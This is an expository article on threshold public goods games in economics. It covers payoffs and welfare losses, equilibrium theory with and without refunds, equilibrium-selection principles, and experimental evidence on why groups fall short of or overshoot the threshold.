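# Threshold public goods games: coordination, over-contribution and social welfare

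## The game and how its welfare is counted

A threshold public goods game is a model of people who pay jointly for something that has a minimum price. Suppose four neighbours share a private lane, and a contractor charges 2,000 euros to resurface it. Each neighbour has 1,000 euros to spare and values a smooth lane at 1,000 euros. Without talking it over, each decides how much money to put in an envelope. If the envelopes hold at least 2,000 euros in total, the contractor does the work and all four neighbours can drive on the new surface, including any who gave nothing. Economists call the repair a public good because nobody can keep out those who did not pay.

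The neighbours can collect too little or too much. If they collect 1,900 euros, the contractor does not come, and they cannot recover the money, which they have already spent on a survey and a deposit. If they collect 2,300 euros, the extra 300 does not make the lane any smoother.

The same structure appears at very different scales. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, gives the examples of friends pooling money for a party that none of them could afford alone, and governments cutting greenhouse-gas emissions to keep global warming below a critical level. Contributions can also be time. Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf (2021), in *Steady steps versus sudden shifts*, describe residents who want solar panels on a shared roof. Some of them must spend time gathering information and winning over a majority, and that time is lost if the vote fails. Grund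 and Monschau (2025), in *Facing Inflated Rules*, describe a supervisor who asks the whole team for extra hours to get an important order out on Friday, although slightly fewer hours would have been enough.

Psychologists often call the threshold public goods game a "step-level public good", and economists often call it a "provision point" or "discrete public good". The provision point is the threshold, the total contribution at which the group gets the good.

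### How it differs from the linear game

The better-known public goods game has no threshold. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, describes a simple version in which four students receive $5 each and can privately put any part of it in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the student who gave it and $1.50 to the other three together. For a student who cares only about money, giving nothing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. If all four give nothing, each goes home with $5, but if all four give everything, each goes home with $10. By Ledyard's account, students usually contribute between 40% and 60% of the total that would be best for the group.

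In the linear game, every dollar given is worth two dollars to the group, so contributors can give too little but never too much, and each missing dollar does the same modest harm. With a threshold, the whole benefit comes at a single point. For the lane, the first 1,999 euros achieve nothing, the next euro brings the group 4,000 euros' worth of benefit, and any euro after that achieves nothing. Over-contribution, in the sense of money that buys nothing, is possible only because of the threshold.

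Abele and Stasser (2005), in *Continuous versus Step-Level Public Good Games*, object that psychologists use threshold games to study problems that have no clear threshold. Each additional cow on a common pasture makes the grazing a little worse, and each gallon drawn from a lake makes the next one a little harder to supply. They recommend a tilted S-shaped curve for such cases. Their objection is strong for pastures and lakes but much weaker where a contractor's price, a quorum or a minimum order sets a clear threshold.

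### The payoffs

Let *n* be the number of players. Each player starts with an endowment *e* and chooses a contribution *c* between zero and *e*. *C* is the sum of all contributions, *T* is the threshold, and *v* is what the good is worth to each player. A player's payoff is then:

- *e* − *c*, if *C* is less than *T*
- *e* − *c* + *v*, if *C* is at least *T*

The value *v* does not depend on a player's own contribution, so players are tempted to let others contribute. It also does not depend on how far the total exceeds the threshold, so any excess adds no benefit.

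The standard form of the game has no refund and no rebate. A refund returns contributions when the group misses the threshold, as in a money-back guarantee. A rebate returns or uses whatever the group gave beyond the threshold. "Threshold game" without further qualification means the standard form. Grund and Monschau use "refund" and "rebate" the other way round, so the definitions are worth checking in the original papers.

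Feige's version of the game is more general. Players may differ in their endowments, in what the good is worth to them and in what a unit of contribution costs them, and a refund rate between 0 and 1 sets the share of a failed contribution that is returned. He also shows that the game stays the same if the good prevents a loss instead of providing a gain. If each player receives *v* in advance and loses it when the group misses the threshold, every payoff is unchanged. A fund for a new footbridge and a fund for a flood wall can therefore have identical payoffs, although people may feel differently about them.

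From here on, the numerical example has four players with 10 tokens each, a threshold of 20 tokens, and a good worth 10 tokens to each player. These numbers match the lane example, with one token for every 100 euros, and Grund and Monschau used them in two of their five experimental treatments. The equal share, which is the threshold divided by the number of players, is 5 tokens. If all four give 5, each ends with 15 tokens. If nobody gives, each ends with 10. If three give 5 and the fourth gives nothing, the total is 15 and the project fails, so the three contributors end with 5 tokens each and the fourth with 10.

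The group receives 40 tokens of benefit in total if it meets the threshold of 20. Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, call the total benefit divided by the threshold, *nv*/*T*, the step return. Here it is 2. They devised it as the counterpart of the return per dollar in the linear game, which is 50 cents in Ledyard's version. If the step return were below 1, the good would be worth less than it costs, and the group would do better without it.

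### Social welfare and the two losses

Social welfare in this game is the sum of the players' payoffs. If *E* is the sum of all endowments, welfare is *E* − *C* when the group misses the threshold and *E* − *C* + *nv* when it reaches it. Each token contributed lowers welfare by one token in both cases, so a group that reaches the threshold does best by contributing exactly *T*. Welfare is then *E* − *T* + *nv*, the highest possible as long as the step return is above 1.

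Subtracting the actual welfare from this maximum gives the two losses:

- After an excess, the group has lost *C* − *T*, the tokens that bought nothing.
- After a shortfall, the group has lost *nv* − (*T* − *C*). It goes without the whole benefit *nv*, but its members still hold the *T* − *C* tokens that the good would have cost them in addition.

In the example, *E* is 40 and *nv* is 40, which gives these results:

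| Total contributed | Outcome | Social welfare | Loss against the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody gives | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | shortfall of 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 19 | shortfall of 1 | 21 | 39 |
| 20 | exact provision | 60 | 0 |
| 21 | excess of 1 | 59 | 1 |
| 25 | excess of 5 | 55 | 5 |
| 40 | everybody gives everything | 40 | 20 |

Falling one token short of the threshold costs the group 39 tokens, while exceeding it by one costs 1. The loss from a shortfall also grows as the group gets closer to the threshold, because members have contributed more to a project they do not get. A group that collects 19 tokens is 19 tokens worse off than a group that contributes nothing.

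In this example, the largest possible excess wastes 20 tokens, which is also the loss from the mildest failure, in which nobody gives. An excess cannot do more damage than a failure as long as the players' combined endowments are no more than the good's total value to the group. When people have far more money than the project could be worth to them, as most donors to a small appeal do, a very large excess can in principle waste more than a failure.

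Because the losses are lopsided, a group that does not know in advance what its members will give can benefit from extra contributions. An additional token costs the group 1 for certain, and reaching the threshold is worth 40, so the token benefits the group on average if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. Contributions that turn out to exceed the threshold may therefore have been reasonable insurance when they were made.

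Experimenters often report welfare as a percentage of the maximum, a measure that Ledyard describes as standard. Exact provision scores 100%, one surplus token 98%, no contributions at all 67% and one missing token 35%. These percentages depend heavily on the endowments, so comparing them across experiments with different endowments can mislead. If each of the four players had 100 tokens, a total contribution of 19 would still leave the group 39 tokens below the maximum, but the score would be 91%.

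Two simpler measures are also common. The success rate is the share of group decisions that reach the threshold, and the exact-provision rate, which Grund and Monschau call the efficiency rate, is the share that meet it exactly. Both rates ignore amounts, so a group with one surplus token counts the same as a group with twenty. Calculating the welfare of a set of groups also requires the size of each excess and shortfall.

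The sum of payoffs does not reflect how they are distributed. If two players give 10 tokens each and the other two give nothing, the payoffs are 10, 10, 20 and 20, and welfare is 60, the same as when everybody gives 5 and ends with 15. Many people would not think the two outcomes equally good. The sum also does not count any satisfaction that players take in giving, or the benefit to people outside the group who enjoy the good, like the additional guests at the party in Feige's example.

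### Why a group can miss

Avoiding both losses is difficult because each player chooses alone, even though all of them want the good and know the threshold.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The linear game has one, in which nobody gives anything. The threshold game has this equilibrium too, along with others in which the group hits the threshold exactly. For example, if all four players give 5, a player who cuts back to 4 saves one token but loses ten. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, point out that a threshold may therefore make voluntary giving more efficient. In their experiment, where each group played only once, groups often failed to coordinate, and the thresholds that the experimenters imposed were ineffective at best and often made matters worse.

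In the example, four players can give exactly 20 tokens in 891 ways using whole numbers, such as 5 each or 10, 10, 0 and 0. This makes the game a coordination problem, a situation in which players do well only if their choices fit together and more than one combination fits. People sometimes solve such problems by choosing whatever they expect everyone else to notice. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point, and the equal share is the obvious candidate here.

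The players' interests still conflict over who pays. Ledyard compares the threshold game to the game of Chicken. In his two-player version, one contribution is enough to provide the good, and each player wants the good but would prefer that the other pay for it. If one player pays, the payer earns 6 and the other earns 10. If both pay, each earns 6, and if neither pays, each earns 4.

A player's best choice therefore depends on what the others contribute, which the player cannot see. If the other three give 15 tokens in total, the best reply is 5. If they give 20, the best reply is nothing. It is also nothing if they give 8, since even a contribution of 10 would leave the group two tokens short. A player is pivotal when his or her contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold. Abele and Stasser stress that players do not know whether the group needs their contribution, or how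 much of it, so no choice is best in all circumstances. Strategic uncertainty is the usual term for not knowing what the other players will do, even when one knows every rule of the game, including the threshold.

### Where the game came from

In 1969 the economist Peter Bohm ran a forerunner of the threshold public goods game with Swedish radio and television. According to Ledyard, Bohm asked residents of Stockholm how much they would pay to watch a comedy programme they had not seen, and told them they would see it if the total of their stated amounts covered a cost of 500 kronor.

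The sociologist Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames put a threshold into a more abstract experiment in 1979. Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, explain that many public goods are "lumpy". For example, a union that 49% of a workforce joins fails to win recognition or a contract, just as it would with 4.9%. They telephoned high-school students in Wisconsin and, in the simplest condition, gave each of them 225 tokens. Students could keep a token, which was then worth one cent, or put it into a group fund that they believed they shared with 79 others. The fund paid the whole group $54 for a total just under 8,000 tokens and $320 for 8,000.

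Across all conditions the students contributed 51% of their tokens, almost the same share as in a version without the jump. Ledyard warns against reading too much into this similarity, since the version without the jump still paid out in steps of 2,000 tokens and so had several small thresholds. The supposedly large groups also had only four real members. Contributions beyond 8,000 tokens were not wasted, because the fund's payment kept rising, to $450 at the maximum of 18,000, and the increase was slightly more than the additional tokens would have earned if kept private.

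Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) observed waste in the experiments they reported in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*. Each participant could give a fixed sum or nothing, and the group received the good only if enough members gave. When participants could not talk to one another, 35% of the groups fell short, and slightly more than half of the successful groups had more contributors than they needed.

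A year later, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) worked out the Nash equilibria of this all-or-nothing game with and without a refund, and used them to discuss the experimental results. Under both rules, they found an equilibrium in which exactly the required number of people contribute.

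## Equilibrium theory: why exact provision is stable and excess is not

Exact provision is an equilibrium both in Palfrey and Rosenthal's all-or-nothing game and when players can contribute any amount. The proof assumes only that no player is able and willing to pay for the whole project alone. The four-player example meets this assumption because the threshold is 20 tokens and each player has only 10.

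### The equilibria of the standard game

Depending on the total *C*, every outcome of the game falls into one of four cases:

- *C* is greater than *T*. At least one player has given something. That player can cut the contribution by the amount of the excess, or to zero if it was smaller than the excess. The total stays at or above *T*, so the player still receives *v* and keeps the tokens saved. An outcome with an excess is therefore never an equilibrium.
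- *C* is more than zero but less than *T*. The group does not get the good, so anyone who gave something would do better by giving nothing. This is not an equilibrium either.
- *C* is zero. A single player would have to pay the whole threshold to change anything, and by assumption nobody will. Zero contribution is an equilibrium.
- *C* equals *T*. A player who adds to the contribution gets nothing for the extra tokens. A player who cuts it loses *v* and can save at most the whole contribution. Nobody gains by changing, as long as nobody is paying more than *v*.

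The pure-strategy equilibria, in which players do not choose at random, are therefore zero contribution by everyone and every division of exactly *T* in which nobody contributes more than *v*. This limit has no effect in the example, because each player has only 10 tokens and values the good at 10. If each player had 15 tokens, a division of 15, 5, 0 and 0 would not be an equilibrium, because the first player would end with 10 tokens but could keep 15 by contributing nothing. Feige states the same result for players who value the good differently, with each player's own value as the limit.

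An unstable excess can turn into a shortfall instead of shrinking to zero. Suppose all four players give 6, for a total of 24. Each would prefer to give only 2 if the others still gave their 18. If all four cut their contributions to 2, the total drops to 8, the project fails, and social welfare falls from 56 to 32. The proof shows only that someone has a reason to give less, and if several people do so at once, the group can end up much worse off.

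The argument also depends on the group playing only once. Feige notes that many more outcomes become equilibria when the same players meet repeatedly, because they can punish one another by withholding contributions. Suppose the four play twice, and all expect each player to give 6 in the first round and 5 in the second, or nothing in the second if anyone gave less than 6 in the first. A player who cuts to 2 in the first round saves 4 tokens but ends the second round with 10 tokens instead of 15, a net loss of 1. A first-round excess of 4 is therefore part of an equilibrium. Nobody gains from the excess, and giving 5 in both rounds would also be an equilibrium.

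Zero contribution is no longer a credible outcome when players contribute in sequence and can see the running total. The last players have good reason to pay a large share, since provision depends on them, and the earlier players can contribute less. According to Feige, experiments rarely produce this unequal split.

### How many exact divisions there are

Each way for four players to give exactly 20 whole tokens corresponds to a row of 20 tokens and three dividers that separate the players' shares. Choosing 3 of the 23 positions for the dividers gives 1,771 arrangements, but some require a player to give more than the maximum of 10. If one player gives at least 11, the remaining 9 tokens can be divided among the four players in 220 ways. Any of the four could be that player, so 880 arrangements are impossible. None of these is counted twice, because two players giving at least 11 each would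 give at least 22 tokens. This leaves 891 ways to give exactly 20.

Of the 891 equilibria with exact provision, only the one in which each player gives 5 tokens treats all players alike. In 258 of them, at least one player gives all 10 tokens and would do equally well by giving nothing. In the other 633, any player who alone changed their contribution would lose.

Although there are many such equilibria, players are unlikely to reach one by chance. Four players with eleven options each can produce 14,641 combinations. If they chose at random, their contributions would exactly meet the threshold of 20 about 6% of the time, exceed it 47% of the time and fall short 47% of the time.

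### What a refund changes

A player who gives 5 tokens ends up with 15 if the group succeeds. If the group fails, the player ends up with 10 under a full refund and 5 without one. Rauchdobler and colleagues describe the refund as insurance against wasting a contribution. A refund rate of one half gives partial insurance, so the player loses 2.5 tokens if the group fails.

The refund does not remove the temptation to let others contribute, and the proofs for excess and exact provision stay the same. It changes the case where the total is between zero and *T*. Without a refund, contributors to a failing project would have done better to keep their tokens. With a full refund they get their tokens back, so they have no reason to change their contributions unless one of them could close the gap alone for less than *v*.

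Suppose all four players in the refund game offer 3 tokens. For any one player, the other three offer 9 in total, so that player would need to offer 11 to meet the threshold, which is more than anyone has. Nobody can gain by changing their offer, so this failure is an equilibrium. If all four offer 4 tokens, a player who raises their offer to 8 meets the threshold and ends with 12 tokens instead of 10, so that failure is not an equilibrium. In whole tokens, the refund game has 1,160 failing equilibria, including the one in which nobody gives. Without a refund, that is the only failing equilibrium.

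Palfrey and Rosenthal found the same pattern in their all-or-nothing game, where every pure equilibrium without a refund remains an equilibrium with one, and the refund adds others. The added equilibria in which the good is not provided are weak, since each player is indifferent between their own choice and several alternatives. Without a full refund, zero contribution is a strict equilibrium, because anyone who gives alone loses money.

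### Bagnoli and Lipman's result

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, used this weakness to argue that voluntary contributions can be fully efficient. In their model, residents collect money for a streetlight. Everyone knows the light's cost and its value to each resident. Each resident may offer any amount. If the offers cover the cost, the collector buys the light and keeps any excess. Otherwise, the collector returns all the money.

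Bagnoli and Lipman compare the game's equilibria with the core, the set of outcomes that no group of residents could improve on for its own members with its own money. If the light is worth more to the residents together than it costs, the core contains all outcomes in which they buy it, their payments add up exactly to the cost, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to him or her. They prove that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium than Nash's, the equilibria of the contribution game lead to exactly these outcomes.

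They illustrate the definition with two residents who each value the light at 0.6, when it costs 1. Both offering nothing is a Nash equilibrium, because neither wants to pay the full cost alone. In a perfect equilibrium, each player's choice must also remain best when there is a tiny chance that the other makes a mistake. The light can still go unprovided in a perfect equilibrium, because if the other resident's most likely mistake is to offer 1, that mistake would cover the full cost and offering nothing would still be best.

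Offering 1 for something worth 0.6 is a strange mistake, though, because a smaller offer can never do worse. Bagnoli and Lipman therefore delete such dominated strategies first and allow mistakes only among the remaining offers. Now nobody offers more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 can never complete the total. An offer between 0.4 and 0.6 sometimes can, and it costs nothing if it fails. Both residents therefore offer more than 0.4, and any remaining gap is smaller than 0.6, so either would gain by closing it. This leaves only a total of exactly 1, which Bagnoli and Lipman call an undominated perfect equilibrium.

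In the four-player example, the refund makes it worthwhile to offer tokens even when the other players rarely do. Suppose each of the other three offers nothing 99% of the time and 7 tokens 1% of the time. If the fourth player offers 6 tokens, the total reaches the threshold when exactly two of the others offer 7, which happens about 3 times in 10,000 and earns the fourth player 4 tokens. The offer is wasted if all three others offer 7, which happens once in a million. In every other case the fourth player gets the 6 tokens back, so offering them is better than offering nothing. Without a refund, the same player would lose 6 tokens almost every time.

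The result still holds if the collector rebates the excess, as long as offering another dollar never raises a contributor's rebate by more than a dollar. The exact divisions are also strong Nash equilibria, meaning that no group of players could change their offers together and all come out ahead.

Bagnoli and Lipman acknowledge that assuming complete information is a limitation. Residents who do not know what the light is worth to others may offer too little, accepting a lower chance of getting the light in return for a lower payment. Small amounts of this uncertainty do little harm in the single-streetlight game. Uncertainty about the cost can be more harmful, and *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* proves that the equilibria then often provide too little of the good.

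The sharp drop at the threshold also matters. In another of their examples, two residents each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so buying both is efficient. To pay for both, at least one resident must give 1 or more. If that resident gives 1 less, they lose only the second light, worth 0.7 to them, and keep the first. They gain by giving less, so efficient provision is not an equilibrium. Bagnoli and Lipman restore efficiency by collecting for one light at a time in successive rounds, though the proof needs an even stricter definition of equilibrium.

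Their theorem rules out failure as an equilibrium, but it does not help players choose among the remaining exact divisions. In the four-player example, one player may expect everyone to contribute 5 tokens while another expects the others to cover most of the cost. Both can act sensibly on their expectations, and the group can still miss or overshoot the threshold.

### All-or-nothing contributions and excess by chance

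The coordination problem is easiest to study in Palfrey and Rosenthal's all-or-nothing game, where the group gets the good if at least *k* of its *n* members contribute. With five players and three contributors needed, there are ten equilibria with exactly three contributors, one for each possible trio, and one in which nobody contributes. Fully refunding contributions when the threshold is missed adds five more, in which one person contributes and the good is not provided.

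The players have no way to settle which trio it will be. If they cannot tell one another apart and cannot talk, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. Unless everyone holds back, this requires a mixed strategy, in which each player gives with some probability *p*. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, restate Palfrey and Rosenthal's condition for it. A player will randomise only if giving and not giving pay equally well on average. Without a refund, giving costs *c* for certain and brings an additional *v* only if the player is pivotal, which happens when exactly *k* − 1 of the others give. The two options are therefore equal when the chance of being pivotal is *c*/*v*:

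(*n* − 1 choose *k* − 1) × *p*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) = *c*/*v*

In a game with five players, suppose three must give for the project to succeed, and a contribution costs about 35% of what the good is worth to each player. If everyone gives with probability 0.6, the chance that exactly two of the other four give is also about 35%, so this is an equilibrium. On average three people give, which is the number needed, but the actual number varies. The project fails about 32% of the time, gets exactly three contributors 35% of the time and has too many 34% of the time. All five players are rational, self-interested and know the rules, so the excess arises only because they cannot coordinate.

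If the good is worth 10 tokens to each player and everyone randomises, the group earns about 16 tokens less on average than under exact provision. Only about 1.4 of these tokens are lost to surplus contributions, although excess is slightly more frequent than failure. Each player earns 4.75 tokens on average from the project. In an equilibrium where a fixed set of three players contributes, those three earn 6.54 each and the others earn 10, so even the contributors do better than when everyone randomises.

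Palfrey and Rosenthal show that for every mixed equilibrium without a refund there is one with a refund in which more people contribute on average. In this example the effect is as follows:

| | Probability of giving | Shortfall | Exact provision | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 0.60 | 32% | 35% | 34% |
| Full refund | 0.66 | 22% | 33% | 44% |

The refund makes excess contributions more common, which raises the average loss from them to 2 tokens. The group's total average loss still falls, from about 16 tokens to about 11.

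The no-refund game has a second mixed equilibrium, in which everyone gives with probability 0.4. It is unstable because if players gave slightly more often, their chance of being pivotal would rise above 35%, making giving more attractive. The opposite happens at 0.6, where more frequent giving makes each player less likely to be pivotal.

Nöldeke and Peña prove that when a group grows but the required number of contributors stays the same, each member gives less often, the project succeeds less often and everyone earns less, even in the best equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. In the example, a group of seven would not provide the good at all in such an equilibrium, because no player's chance of being pivotal can exceed 33%, which is below the 35% needed to justify the cost of giving.

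Palfrey and Rosenthal concluded that mixed equilibria "disappear" in large groups. Nöldeke and Peña refine this by showing that, when the cost of contributing is low enough, an equilibrium with some giving exists at every group size. As the group grows, each person's probability of giving shrinks towards zero, but the probability of reaching the threshold need not.

### Theories of which equilibrium players choose

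With so many equilibria, game theorists have looked for principles that single one out. The simplest is payoff dominance, under which players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the alternatives. In the four-player example, this rules out zero contribution if the alternative is 5 tokens each. It doesn't single out one of the exact divisions, because moving from one to another always makes someone contribute more.

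Risk dominance depends on how confident a player must be in the others. Suppose the four players have agreed to give 5 tokens each, and each can either do so or give nothing. A player who gives 5 tokens gains 5 if all the others do too, and loses 5 if anyone does not. Giving is therefore the better choice only if the chance that all three others give is above one half, which requires a chance of more than 79% for each of them if they decide independently. Giving nothing is better at any chance below that, which is a much wider range, so zero contribution is risk dominant here.

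John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten combined such principles in a 1988 procedure for selecting one equilibrium in any game. They gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, and in symmetric games they considered only equilibria in which all players behave alike. In the example, this procedure selects 5 tokens each. In the five-player all-or-nothing game, it excludes the equilibria in which exactly three players contribute, because the players behave differently. It instead selects the equilibrium in which everyone gives with probability 0.6, so contributions often exceed the threshold. In 1995 Harsanyi gave more weight to risk dominance. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed another approach, global games, in 1993. They assume that each player sees the payoffs with a small private error and examine which equilibrium remains as the error approaches zero.

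Feige points out that Harsanyi and Selten's theory is a normative theory of what rational players should do, so groups that choose differently do not refute it. He wanted a descriptive model because experimenters had found that, under identical rules, some groups consistently reach the threshold while others end up giving nothing. His simplified threshold game assumes that players have already settled on how to divide the required contribution, and that each player gives either the assigned share or nothing.

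From Harsanyi's 1995 work he took the idea that an equilibrium is more likely the wider the range of expectations that favour it. In the example, honouring the agreement is the better choice when the chance of each other player doing so is between 79% and 100%. This range covers 21% of the scale, and Feige uses 21% as the predicted success rate. For *n* identical players who share the cost equally, with a step return *SR* and a refund rate *r*, the formula is:

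success rate = 1 − ((1 − *r*) / (*SR* − *r*))^(1/(*n* − 1))

| Players | Step return | Refund rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 21% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 7% |

With four players and no refund, paying an equal share becomes risk dominant only when the step return exceeds 8. If each share is 5 tokens, the good would have to be worth more than 40 tokens to each player.

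Feige compared the formula with his review of earlier experiments and with Croson and Marks' statistical analysis of them. As the formula predicts, success is more common with higher step returns, higher refund rates and smaller groups. The formula's numerical predictions are less reliable. Feige assumes without proof that the width of a range of expectations can serve as a probability. The simplified game also cannot produce an excess, and it treats the project as lost if one person drops out, whereas in the full game others can give more to make up the difference. With a full refund, the formula predicts certain success, but real groups sometimes fail, so Feige adds a small cost of receiving a refund.

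### Bolle's test

Bolle (2017), in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection*, tested several of these principles with 432 participants in Germany. They played all-or-nothing games in groups of four for 32 rounds, with new groups in every round. The threshold was one, two, three or four contributors, and each threshold applied for eight consecutive rounds. In two of the four treatments, contributing cost every player 40% of the value of the good. One of these two reversed the game, so that contributing earned money and could harm the group. In the other two treatments, costs differed between players and ranged from 10% to 40% of the value.

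The clearest test is the game in which all four players must contribute. Excess is impossible, and the only pure-strategy equilibria are that everybody gives or nobody does. Risk dominance and global games both select the equilibrium in which nobody gives, but about 75% of players cooperated in the two treatments with equal cost ratios, and more than 90% in the two with unequal ones. Bolle and Spiller (2021), in *Cooperation against all predictions*, later reported cooperation rates between 70.3% and 99.7% in four such games, although three prominent selection theories favoured no cooperation in all of them.

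The lower figure is less surprising than it looks. If each of the other three players gives 75% of the time, all three give about 42% of the time, slightly more than the 40% needed to justify the cost. Players who expected this much cooperation were right to give, and the theories predicted too little of it.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Bolle cites studies of similar games in which play drifted towards giving nothing, and one in which only about a third of players contributed when they could not communicate. The low cost of contributing and repeated play with changing partners may have helped his participants. The global-games method works only if one player's contribution makes contributing more attractive to the others. When fewer than four contributors are enough, another person's contribution can make one's own unnecessary, so Bolle could apply the method only to the game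 that needed all four.

Harsanyi and Selten's selection did better, but it accounted for only about 40% of decisions in the two treatments with equal cost ratios. Bolle's explanation is that players differ in which equilibrium they consider appropriate. By his estimate, the largest group, roughly half or more of the participants, looks for the best equilibrium among those that treat everyone alike. A smaller group looks for the most efficient equilibrium, even if only some players pay. A further 10% to 20% always contribute, and about 5% never do. When two contributors are enough, a group of four can easily include one player who always gives, one who gives because efficiency seems to require it, and two who give at random. Some of the group's contributions will then be surplus.

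## Why individuals give more than is needed

Players who always contribute are only one source of surplus tokens. Players who care only about their own payoff can also have good reason to give more than an equal share. Others round up an awkward amount, want to do their part, enjoy giving, misread the rules or make a mistake. Several of these causes can operate in one group, so experimenters can't tell from the total alone why a group gave 24 tokens instead of 20. They need observations that fit one cause and not the others.

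### Insurance against the others giving too little

Suppose there is no refund and a player in the four-player example expects the other three to give about 15 tokens in total, an average of 5. The player puts the chance of a total of 15 at 40%, of 14 or 16 at 20% each, and of 13 or 17 at 10% each.

If the player gives 5, the project goes ahead whenever the others give at least 15, which has a 70% chance. The expected gain over keeping all 10 tokens is 70% of the project's benefit of 10, minus the 5 tokens given, which is 2. If the player gives 6, the project also goes ahead when the others give 14, which raises the chance of success to 90% and the expected gain to 3. A seventh token makes success certain but adds only one token of expected benefit, so the expected gain stays at 3. The best reply is therefore to give 6 or 7, more than the equal share.

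| Contribution | Chance of success if the others give 13–17 | Expected gain | Chance of success if the others give 16–20 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 0% | −2 | 70% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | −2 | 90% | 6 |
| 4 | 30% | −1 | 100% | 6 |
| 5 | 70% | 2 | 100% | 5 |
| 6 | 90% | 3 | 100% | 4 |
| 7 | 100% | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| 8 | 100% | 2 | 100% | 2 |

If all four players reason this way, the group collects between 24 and 28 tokens. Each player gives extra because they expect the others to give 5, so all four underestimate the total.

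Suppose each player gave 6 and the group plays again. Each has seen a total of 24 and expects the others to give about 18, with the same spread as before, so from 16 to 20. The best reply, shown in the right-hand columns of the table, drops to 3 or 4. If everyone follows it, the group collects at most 16 tokens, the project fails, and social welfare falls from 56 to between 24 and 28. It is then difficult for the group to recover, because a player who has just seen everyone give 4 expects about 12 from the others, and no contribution then has a positive expected gain.

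As in the earlier case of an unstable excess, the total contribution swings because all four players adjust their contributions at the same time, each as if the others would not change theirs.

Giving extra as insurance can also produce a small excess that lasts. Suppose the others' total always varies by accident, and two players aim to give 5 tokens while two aim to give 6. A player who aims for 5 expects 17 from the others, and one who aims for 6 expects 16, so both expect a group total of 22. If the spread around the others' expected total is the same in both cases, all four are making a best reply.

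Real players adjust less sharply than in the example. In *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games*, Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright (2021) analysed the choices of 290 participants playing in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds, usually with a threshold of 125. For each round, they calculated which contribution would have earned each player the most, given what the others gave. When a group fell short, about half of the players who could have profited by closing the gap gave more in the next round, and 10% to 17% gave less. After an excess, just under 40% gave less and 12% to 20% gave more.

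On average, players moved roughly a quarter of the way towards the contribution that would have been best. That is still enough for a group of five to overcorrect. If the group collects 20 tokens too many and each member cuts 5, the total drops by 25 and the group ends 5 short. Each gap between the total and the threshold is a quarter the size of the previous one, so the total would settle near the threshold if nothing else disturbed it. In the four-player example, where everyone moves the whole way, each gap is three times as large as the last.

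Even players who chose at random would sometimes seem to correct their contributions, because a random choice after an unusually high contribution is likely to be lower. Alberti and colleagues therefore compared their participants with simulated random players. Participants raised their contributions after a missed opportunity more often than the simulated players did in seven of the eight versions of the game. They cut them after an excess more often in only four, so the evidence that people correct an excess is weaker.

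### When an extra token is worth giving

Without a refund, a player gains from adding a token if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/*v*, which is 10 percentage points in the example. The group gains if the increase is more than 1/(*nv*), or 2.5 points, as the earlier welfare calculation showed. A token that adds between 2.5 and 10 points therefore benefits the group but leaves the player who gives it worse off on average. The seventh token adds exactly 10 points, so the player is indifferent to giving it, although it raises the group's expected welfare by 3 tokens.

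Uncertainty can also favour giving less. Suppose the player thinks the others are equally likely to give any total from 10 to 20 tokens. Each extra token the player gives then raises the chance of success by only 9 percentage points, so the player does best by giving nothing. But the group would gain most if the player gave all 10 tokens.

Psychologists have studied this reaction as fear of wasting one's contribution. Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, had twelve groups of five play an all-or-nothing game that required three contributors. In one version, players might hold back either to free ride on the others or to avoid losing their contribution if too few gave. The other two versions each removed one of these motives. Both motives reduced giving, and the wish to free ride reduced it more.

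A full refund removes the fear of loss, but it also gives the player less reason to contribute extra as insurance against missing the threshold. With a refund and the first set of beliefs in the example, giving 6 tokens is still the best reply, but its advantage over giving 5 shrinks from 1 token to 0.1.

### What players expect of each other

If players give extra as insurance against others giving too little, the amount they add should depend on their beliefs. A player who is certain that the others will give 15 tokens has no reason to give more than the 5 needed to reach the threshold, but a player who is slightly unsure has a reason to give more.

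Rapoport (1985), in *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, worked out the best decisions in an all-or-nothing game under three assumptions about a player's beliefs about whether others will give. The player may think everyone else is equally likely to give, may assign each person a separate probability drawn from a range, or may sort the others into subsets and assign the same probability to everyone in a subset.

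Differences in how likely each member is to give can matter even when the expected number of contributors is the same. Suppose a group of five needs three contributors. If a player thinks each of the other four has a 50% chance of giving, the chance that exactly two give, which would make the player pivotal, is 37.5%. If the player thinks two of them are 90% likely to give and the other two 10% likely, the expected number is still two, but the chance of being pivotal is 69%. If a contribution costs half of what the good is worth to the player, the player should give in the second case but not in the first.

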